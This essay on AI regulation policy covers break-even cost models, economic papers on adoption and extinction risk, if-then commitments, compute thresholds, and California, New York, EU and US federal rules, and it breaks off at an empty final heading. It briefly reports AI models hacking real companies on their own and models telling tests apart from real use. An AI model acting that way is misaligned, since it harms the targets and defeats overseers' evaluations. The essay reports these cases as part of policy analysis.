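The complaint about distraction concerns priorities. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a focus on existential risk distracts from harms that people can already observe. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) thinks that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Robbins compares them to the Archbishop of York, who preached in 1014, while Vikings were ravaging England, that the world was nearing its end.

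Even if this charge were entirely right, AI might still become more powerful than any earlier technology. The charge would show that talking about that possibility has a downside. Researchers can also test whether people who hear more about catastrophic risk care less about present harms, as the charge implies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which were the greater concern overall. The experiments measured concern after people had read only a few headlines, so years of such coverage could still gradually draw attention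 away from immediate harms.

The general public has also had little attention to divert. Only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI reported had expected 2%. Competition is more plausible among legislators and research funders, because a committee has only so many days for hearings and a grant can be spent only once, but the experiments provide no evidence about either group.

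Present and future harms are also hard to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor treat some risks as speculative and give them lower priority, while the AI Futures Project disputes that anyone can separate out such a category. Hacking supports the latter view. In 2024, an AI model breaking into real companies by itself would have counted as a speculative danger, but by September 2026 it had happened several times. Anyone investigating one of those cases is studying a present harm and also learning about future systems. But studying biased hiring software probably reveals little about superintelligence, and someone has to decide how to divide money between the two.

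### Speed, scale and direction

Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments establish less than people assume. Those arguments concern what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each of these three predictions includes a direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

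On this account, the strongest objections dispute only the speed and scale of the change. AI may accelerate research more slowly than enthusiasts expect, remain worse at some things than others, and take decades to spread through the economy. None of this implies that AI will stop improving or that its effects will stay small. Williams also thinks that none of the objections is conclusive, so a responsible sceptic must give real weight in collective decisions to the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

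This is a fair description of the debate in late 2026, when few serious sceptics still predict that AI is about to stop improving. But agreement that AI will keep improving settles less than Williams's title suggests. Someone can accept that and still reject OpenAI's claim that AI will be more powerful than any earlier technology, because that claim is about how large the improvement will be. The urgency of regulation depends on how fast AI improves, which is also disputed.

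Calling a claim "speculative" also confuses being about the future with lacking evidence. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second, while the evidence is against the claim that AI has already doubled the productivity of the average office. Predictions about AI vary widely in how well evidence supports them. Seven years of measurements and a reasonable understanding of the causes support the prediction that models will complete much longer software tasks in 2028 than in 2026. The prediction that AI will surpass every earlier technology in economic output has some support from models of growth and very little from the economy so far. There is almost no evidence that would lead two people independently to estimate the chance of extinction at 25%.

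Sceptics are making predictions too. Those who expect AI to take decades to change society are relying on the history of steam, electricity and computers. That history is evidence, but those technologies could not do research or copy themselves, and nobody knows how much difference this will make.

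## How much regulation an uncertain claim can justify

The last premise of the argument is that technology this powerful, arriving this quickly, calls for rules made in advance. A government can accept this premise without being sure that AI will become so powerful. Towns build flood walls without knowing that a flood is coming, if one is likely enough to justify the expense. Whether a rule for AI is justified likewise depends on the burden it imposes, how much harm it would prevent and how likely that harm is.

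### A break-even calculation

As an illustration, suppose that a set of rules costs $15 billion in total, including the value of any products it delays. Suppose also that AI might cause a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, and that the rules would prevent a tenth of this on average. If the disaster would otherwise happen, the rules save $1 trillion. They pay for themselves if the chance of the disaster is above 1.5%, because 1.5% of $1 trillion is $15 billion. In general:

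break-even probability = C / (r × H)

C is the cost of the rules, H is the harm and r is the share of the harm that the rules prevent. None of these numbers is an estimate. For scale, $10 trillion is about a third of America's annual output, or the value of a million lives at the roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers use.

| Cost of the rules | Share of a $10 trillion harm prevented | Break-even probability |
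|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| $15 billion | 10% | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 1% | 15% |
| $100 billion | 25% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |

Cheap measures can be worthwhile even for people who think a disaster very unlikely, as long as the measures work. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If they gave those same probabilities for the $10 trillion disaster, only the experts would accept the rules that cost $15 billion and prevent a tenth of the harm, but both groups would accept the rules that cost $1 billion.

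A strict rule can pass this test and still be the wrong choice. The $100 billion rules break even at a probability of 4%. But they cost $99 billion more than the $1 billion rules and prevent only a further 20% of the harm, so the extra spending breaks even at about 5%. At a probability of 4.5%, the strict rules would be better than no rules but worse than the light ones.

The share of the harm that a rule would prevent, r, is also uncertain, and some rules could increase the danger. A rule with a 60% chance of preventing a fifth of the harm and a 40% chance of adding a twentieth to it would still prevent a tenth on average. But if a rule is as likely to increase the harm as to reduce it by the same amount, r is zero and no probability of disaster could justify the rule. Evidence that a rule works can therefore matter as much as evidence that the danger is real.

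The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a more careful calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of $10 million per life, at which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger would come within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

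In most of Jones's scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, for example through safety research, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is over $300 billion a year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending came to slightly more than 8% of GDP, according to Quality Digest. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or spending didn't reduce it. These figures are for spending, so they don't directly justify restrictions, whose main drawback may be that people go without benefits.

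### Harms without a limit

The calculation stops being useful if the disaster could kill everyone. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so the $15 billion rules break even if the chance of extinction is about one in 500,000. No evidence could show whether the chance is above or below that. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any rule with the slightest chance of helping is justified at any price.

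If a small chance of infinite harm justifies restricting AI, it also justifies the opposite rule. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Slowing AI down would then carry its own small chance of infinite harm, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger in the long run, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

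One way to avoid the problem of infinite values is to compare risks of the same kind. If a rule lowers the chance of extinction from AI by 0.2 percentage points but raises the chance of extinction from other causes by 0.1, it is a good rule for anyone who wants humanity to survive, however much they value survival. This still requires estimates of both changes, and the evidence for either is very poor.

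### The cost of lead time

Rules also take time to make, and the models keep improving while a legislature debates a law and an agency prepares to enforce it. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow over various lead times, at the doubling time in METR's first paper and at the more recent doubling time.

| Lead time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
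|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |

If a law takes two years to enact and legislators draft it for models that can do a week's work, it will apply to models that can do eleven weeks' work at the slower growth rate, or about two years' work at the faster one. Growth may slow before then, and researchers may not be able to measure horizons that long. But a law that described the models available at drafting in detail would probably be out of date at either rate.

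The same arithmetic gives the latest time a government can start. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks of 4,000 hours and that the best models can now do tasks of 40 hours. At the faster rate, models reach 4,000 hours in two years, so a government that needs two years to act has to start today. At the slower rate, they take nearly four years, so the government can spend almost two years gathering evidence first.

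How long to wait also depends on the cost of the rules. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI will cause the $10 trillion disaster, and that waiting would show for certain whether the danger is real. Waiting avoids the cost of the rules in the 97% of cases where there is no danger, but if the danger is real, the disaster might come before the rules take effect. For the $15 billion rules in the first example, waiting is better unless the chance of such an early disaster is about 50% or higher. For the $1 billion rules, acting now is better if that chance is above about 6.5%. A government can therefore reasonably adopt cheap measures at once and put off expensive ones, even though its estimate of the danger is the same for both.

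### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The philosopher David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, people fully understood the drawbacks of traffic only after they had built suburbs where residents needed to drive. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to favor decisions they could later correct.

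The "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is a version of this problem for a technology that changes very quickly. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about AI's risks comes slowly because tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The report itself drew on evidence from before December 2025, so a legislator who read it a year later was learning about models whose successors could do tasks perhaps ten times as long.

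Rules can become as hard to change as technologies. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A government therefore risks being stuck with a bad rule if it acts early and a harmful technology if it acts late.

Whether it is riskier to decide on regulation too early or too late depends partly on how companies release their models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although customers may have come to rely on it. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the adjustable numbers that make it work. The case for deciding early is therefore stronger for models that anyone can download.

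### When faster progress justifies slower adoption

Economists have formally modeled the same choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage there continues. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely one will ever come. It is therefore best to use the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually.

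A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which they improve. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, per unit of quality. μ is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back to the old technology. ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

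In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because the damage it could do grows at the same rate as its capability. Their numerical example uses a discount rate of 4% and starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, which falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the figure is 500 times. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second.

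The result holds only if damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, adoption is partly irreversible, and people learn about the danger just by waiting. In sectors where damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also say faster adoption could be better if rules could prevent misuse. Much of the effect in the example comes from setting the growth rate just below the discount rate. If growth is 10% a year, the formula works only if the discount rate is above 10%.

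The model concerns the use of AI across the economy, not the training of frontier models, so it gives more support to keeping AI out of power grids for some years than to capping computing power. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use or set up what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt it and high-risk ones have to wait until a set date.

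### Learning about harm by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changes one of these assumptions and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation. He assumes that harm comes to light only when people use AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but that there is a 30% chance it is harmful and does damage of 4 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and if it is, people stop using it. That leaves a 70% chance of a safe benefit in the second period, worth 0.63 today if people value the second period at 90% of the first. The total is 0.43, so trying AI is better than avoiding it. Learning raises the chance of harm above which people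 should refuse AI from 25% to about 39%.

If people can't stop using AI once they start, the second period also has a negative expected value and full adoption is a mistake. Gans finds that irreversibility makes optimistic governments more cautious than they would be if there were nothing to learn. A mildly pessimistic government may still gain by trying AI on a small scale. Gans proposed something similar in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) as an alternative to a pause.

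Which regulatory model is right depends on the harm. A laboratory can find out whether a drug is toxic, and the AI Security Institute could test whether an AI model would take over a simulated network. The effects of chatbots on education over ten years are hard to study in a laboratory. Gans is concerned mainly with harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technology, and largely sets aside the catastrophes that people associate with AGI. This limits the argument, because society can learn from a harm only if it can survive and reverse it.

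### Trading growth against the risk of extinction

An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In its simplest model, running AI for another year raises consumption by a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as:

δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and tries two yearly risks, which he calls "completely made up". If the risk, δ, is 2%, then δ × v is 12%, which is more than the growth rate, so people should stop using AI at once. If the risk is 1%, they should continue until growing wealth has raised v to 10.

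How long people should run AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At that level of risk aversion, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to well-being.

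The acceptable risk is higher if AI also saves lives, because people are then weighing the deaths it might cause against the deaths it would prevent. In slides from November 2025, Jones calculates that even people with a risk aversion of 3, who would otherwise accept only a very small risk, should accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved mortality rates.

In this model nobody can make AI safer, so the only choice is how long to run it. If a rule could cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the best policy would change from stopping at once to continuing. People who care mostly about the benefits of AI may therefore have good reason to want safety rules.

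### Precaution and waiting for evidence

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any risky activity until those who want to do it prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Their main example is nuclear power. They argue that excessive rules made it too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. The European Union uses a milder version that also considers the downsides of regulating, which makes it similar to the break-even calculation.

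Winter and Bullock prefer another rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This seems a sound starting point for most uses of AI. It is less useful for judging the systems in OpenAI's claim, since by hypothesis they would be unlike any earlier technology.

Governments could instead wait for good evidence of harm before regulating. Two papers from 2025 debated how much evidence they should require. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that the first rules for AI should aim to produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

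Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a paper in *Science*. But they also wanted governments to help produce the evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more openness about safety practices and protecting independent researchers. The two groups both favour early rules that make companies disclose more, and differ mainly on how much evidence should come before stricter rules. If governments adopt the early rules, waiting to impose stricter ones becomes less dangerous, because somebody is collecting the evidence in the meantime.

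### Rules that wait for a trigger

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky and published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes making strict rules conditional on a model's capabilities. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would need strong safeguards against misuse and theft. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies have adopted voluntary commitments of this kind. A government could turn them into law.

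A rule that takes effect at a set level of capability, like the milestones that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed, can win over people who doubt that AI will ever reach that level. It also reduces the lead time, since legislators debate the rule before the danger appears. But the rule works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached the trigger, and estimates of a model's time horizon can differ by a factor of ten. A cautious regulator might therefore set the trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level. The rule would then apply about a year early if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly two years early if it doubles every seven. Throughout that time, developers would have to pay for protections they didn't yet need.

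Triggers also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A commitment to install protections is of little use if nobody has invented them, so research on those protections has to start well before a model reaches the trigger.

### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well if they have to. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because it aims to keep as many options open as possible. It rests on four assumptions: AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution is a real possibility within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and building institutions that can provide that oversight takes years.

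In practice this means requiring developers to report test results and security measures to a government agency, protecting employees who disclose dangers, and paying enough to hire people who understand frontier models. It also means funding government testing and helping companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that one abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They would next add audits, which cost somewhat more. They also want agencies to be able to update definitions, because a threshold fixed in a statute can soon become outdated.

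"Radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, since even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost many times over. This goes too far, because by the break-even formula, a programme with a tiny effect may not be worth its cost at any reasonable probability, and some of their measures may do very little. Their case for starting now is stronger, because a government in a hurry can't buy five years of experience in testing models at any price.

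The most serious objection is that a more capable government may use its capacity badly. Regulators with new powers may find reasons to use them, and a government could use them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposal for this reason. They cite a recent dispute in which they believe the US Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The ability to test models is much harder to abuse than the power to shut down a company, but governments will probably want both.

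### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on making society harder to damage. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they compare to nuclear non-proliferation. As training gets cheaper, enforcing such limits would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. If the limits did work, many people would depend on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone using it at once.

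Resilience means being able to absorb a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues list strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions to respond to new threats as examples. They expect other safeguards to fail sometimes. Controls on the chemicals needed for a biological attack also add resilience, since they stop an attacker regardless of which AI model was used.

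Many of these measures are useful even if AI never becomes very powerful. Suppose that better security for hospitals costs $15 billion and prevents $12 billion of losses to ordinary hackers. Then only the remaining $3 billion has to be justified by the risk of the $10 trillion disaster. If the better security would also prevent a tenth of the harm from that disaster, the probability of disaster at which it breaks even falls from 1.5% to 0.3%.

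But some attacks are very hard to recover from. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but nothing comparable can reverse the deaths caused by a pandemic. Resilience would also be a weak defence against a system far more capable than the people resisting it. Restricting access can help with such dangers, if only for a few months, and it helps more if governments and companies use that time to fix the weaknesses the new model has revealed. The two strategies compete for attention and money, but combining a restriction with rapid repairs is better than doing either alone, as long as the restriction is short.

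### Whether more power calls for more regulation

There is a simple argument that a more powerful technology justifies more regulation. It can do more damage, and a company that causes $10 trillion of damage can't pay for it, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company too little reason to be careful. Winter and Bullock note that hardly anyone, however distrustful of regulators, would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons without restriction.

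The opposing argument is that a more powerful technology also does more good, so delaying it does more harm. Furman expects AI to raise productivity growth by one percentage point. If a rule delayed that rise by a year, American output would be about 1% lower in each later year than otherwise. At the economy's present size, that is over $300 billion a year, or roughly $3 trillion over a decade. If AI led to cures for common diseases, people would also die because the cures came late.

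These arguments partly cancel out. Suppose AI is ten times as powerful as expected, and the possible harm and the benefits are both ten times as large. A testing programme that still costs $15 billion and prevents a tenth of the harm now breaks even if the chance of that harm is 0.15%, instead of 1.5%. A pause gives up ten times the benefits to prevent ten times the harm, so its break-even chance stays the same. Greater power thus strengthens the case for rules with a fixed cost far more than the case for a pause. But if, as Jones argues, extra wealth adds less and less to people's well-being while death remains as bad as ever, the harm grows faster than the benefits, and the case for a pause gets stronger too.

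Regulation can also concentrate power in Shevlane and Dafoe's sense, the influence that some people have over others. If the law allows only a few licensed companies to build frontier models, regulators have fewer projects to watch, but each company has more influence over everybody else. If the government runs the only project, the regulator and the developer are the same body. A technology powerful enough to need strict control would also be very valuable to whoever controlled it. This is a good reason to prefer rules that let several independent bodies inspect the developers, and to be wary of emergency powers without an end date. It does little to justify having no rules, since a few companies already control the best models.

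### Measures that suit either forecast

People who expect AI to resemble the internet and people who expect it to surpass every earlier technology can support some of the same measures for different reasons.

| Measure | Value if AI stays an ordinary technology | Value if AI becomes far more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Regulators find out about faulty products | Regulators see warning signs before a larger failure |
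| Government staff who can test models | Agencies can judge the AI they buy | Somebody can tell when a model has reached a trigger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report ordinary negligence | Employees can reveal dangers inside a company |
| Security at AI companies | Rivals find it harder to steal trade secrets | Criminals and hostile states find it harder to steal dangerous models |
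| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | Ordinary hackers do less damage | AI-assisted attacks do less damage |

If-then rules are in nearly the same class, since their main costs begin only after a model reaches a trigger. Audits and mandatory testing cost more, but even a fairly low probability of disaster would justify them if they worked well.

The case for pausing frontier development depends much more on the forecast. If a pause cost $3 trillion in lost growth and prevented half of a $10 trillion harm, it would break even only if the harm had a 60% probability. For a harm ten times as large, the break-even probability would be 6%, with the same lost growth. Preventing half of the harm is a generous assumption, because a pause that only postponed the disaster by a year would prevent very little of it. For a pause to do better, researchers would have to use the time to make AI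 safer, and developers in other countries would have to stop as well.

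## How laws and proposals have answered the question

Legislators have so far mostly enacted less burdensome rules, which people can support whether or not they expect AI to surpass every earlier technology. California already requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The European Union also requires developers to test their models. No legislature has capped the growth of AI capability or banned superintelligence. But in the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on development, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

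### Turning "powerful" into a threshold

A law for powerful AI needs a test that a company can apply to its own models. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test compares AI only with other AI, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a model is more powerful than earlier technologies such as electricity or the hydrogen bomb.

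"Most advanced" is still hard to apply, so the act also sets a threshold for training compute. Regulators presume that a model belongs in the class if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its benchmark results or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

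The usual criticism is that training compute is a poor measure of danger and is becoming a worse one. When the EU drafted its act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from answers generated by a larger one, and can end up far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers, which requires no extra training and so doesn't change its training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar criticism of frontier AI laws around the world, which are largely based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are the way to more capable AI.

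Better algorithms also allow equally capable models to fall below a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 could be matched three years later with about 6 × 10^23, and the EU's presumption would not cover the newer model. SB 53 deals with part of the problem by counting compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it doesn't adjust its threshold for gains in efficiency.

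Defenders of compute thresholds reply that no other measure is available so early. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's chips and bills. Capability tests can be run only once the model exists, and their results are imprecise. Compute also doesn't have to measure danger if it serves only as a first filter, as it does in the EU, where later evidence can overturn the presumption. This seems a good defence of compute thresholds for light duties, because the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do only some testing and paperwork. The defence is weaker if crossing the line lets a government forbid a release.

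A revenue threshold is even easier to check. It spares universities and start-ups that can't afford a compliance department, but a developer's revenue has almost nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still fall below the threshold. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds partly covers this case, since a developer above the compute threshold has some duties whatever its revenue.

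### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked for special rules for the most powerful systems, but it opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

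Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so strict standards would apply even to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, but rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

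The objection about small models is correct, but it is a better argument for a broader law than for a veto, because a rule that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the danger from the rest. The objection about use depends on a view of where AI's power comes from. If AI causes harm only when people deploy it in hospitals, courts or banks, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely believe, regulators should concentrate on those places. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous whichever product they used to access it.

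Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended making developers more open about their safety practices, having outsiders check their claims, and protecting whistleblowers. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of this advice and gives no official the power to stop a release. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

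SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. One airliner crash can exceed that threshold. A legislator who believes AI will never be as powerful as aviation could therefore vote for the law, as long as they accept that a disaster of this size is possible within the next few years.

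### New York, Illinois and Europe

Two other states have followed California's approach, with some additions.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | When they begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce the risks found, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
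| New York, RAISE Act | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further and banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like that law, the amended act applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

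SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits make it harder for a company to publish a safety plan and then quietly ignore it. But auditors may find that a company has perfectly followed a poor plan, and they can't keep its models off the market.

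The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. A company that expected to earn billions from an early release might treat California's fine as a small cost, so SB 53 depends heavily on companies' concern for their reputations.

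All these laws were slow compared with AI progress. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow more than thirtyfold in that year and a half. The duties in these laws have stayed more relevant than this suggests, because a duty such as reporting an incident within 72 hours makes sense however capable the model is.

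### The federal government's position

Congress has passed no general law for frontier models, so federal policy has come mainly from the president and has changed quickly. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop the states from passing their own laws, but the Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article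 on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The United States has no statute allowing it to block a dangerous model, but it used existing trade powers to take two models off the market for 19 days without waiting for legislation. The EU's power to do this did not begin until August. Under the US approach, however, companies can't predict what would lead the government to act, and the public can't tell whether it acted for good reasons. In early November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked.

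In his statements, President Trump is enthusiastic about AI's power but doubts its dangers. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Two weeks later, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. OpenAI had used "superintelligence" in 2023 to distinguish future systems from the AI of the time. The order blurs that distinction, on which special rules for superintelligence depend.

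On the same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

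In early October, Trump rejected proposals for joint AI safety work with China, although his administration had taken steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. He softened slightly in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

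These positions are easier to reconcile if power means influence over other countries. On that view, AI may well be the most powerful technology ever, and the United States should develop it quickly because a rule that slows American companies gives China more influence. The argument is sound if whoever builds the most capable systems can control them, but building them first is no advantage if the companies can't keep control.

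### How Amodei's advice changed

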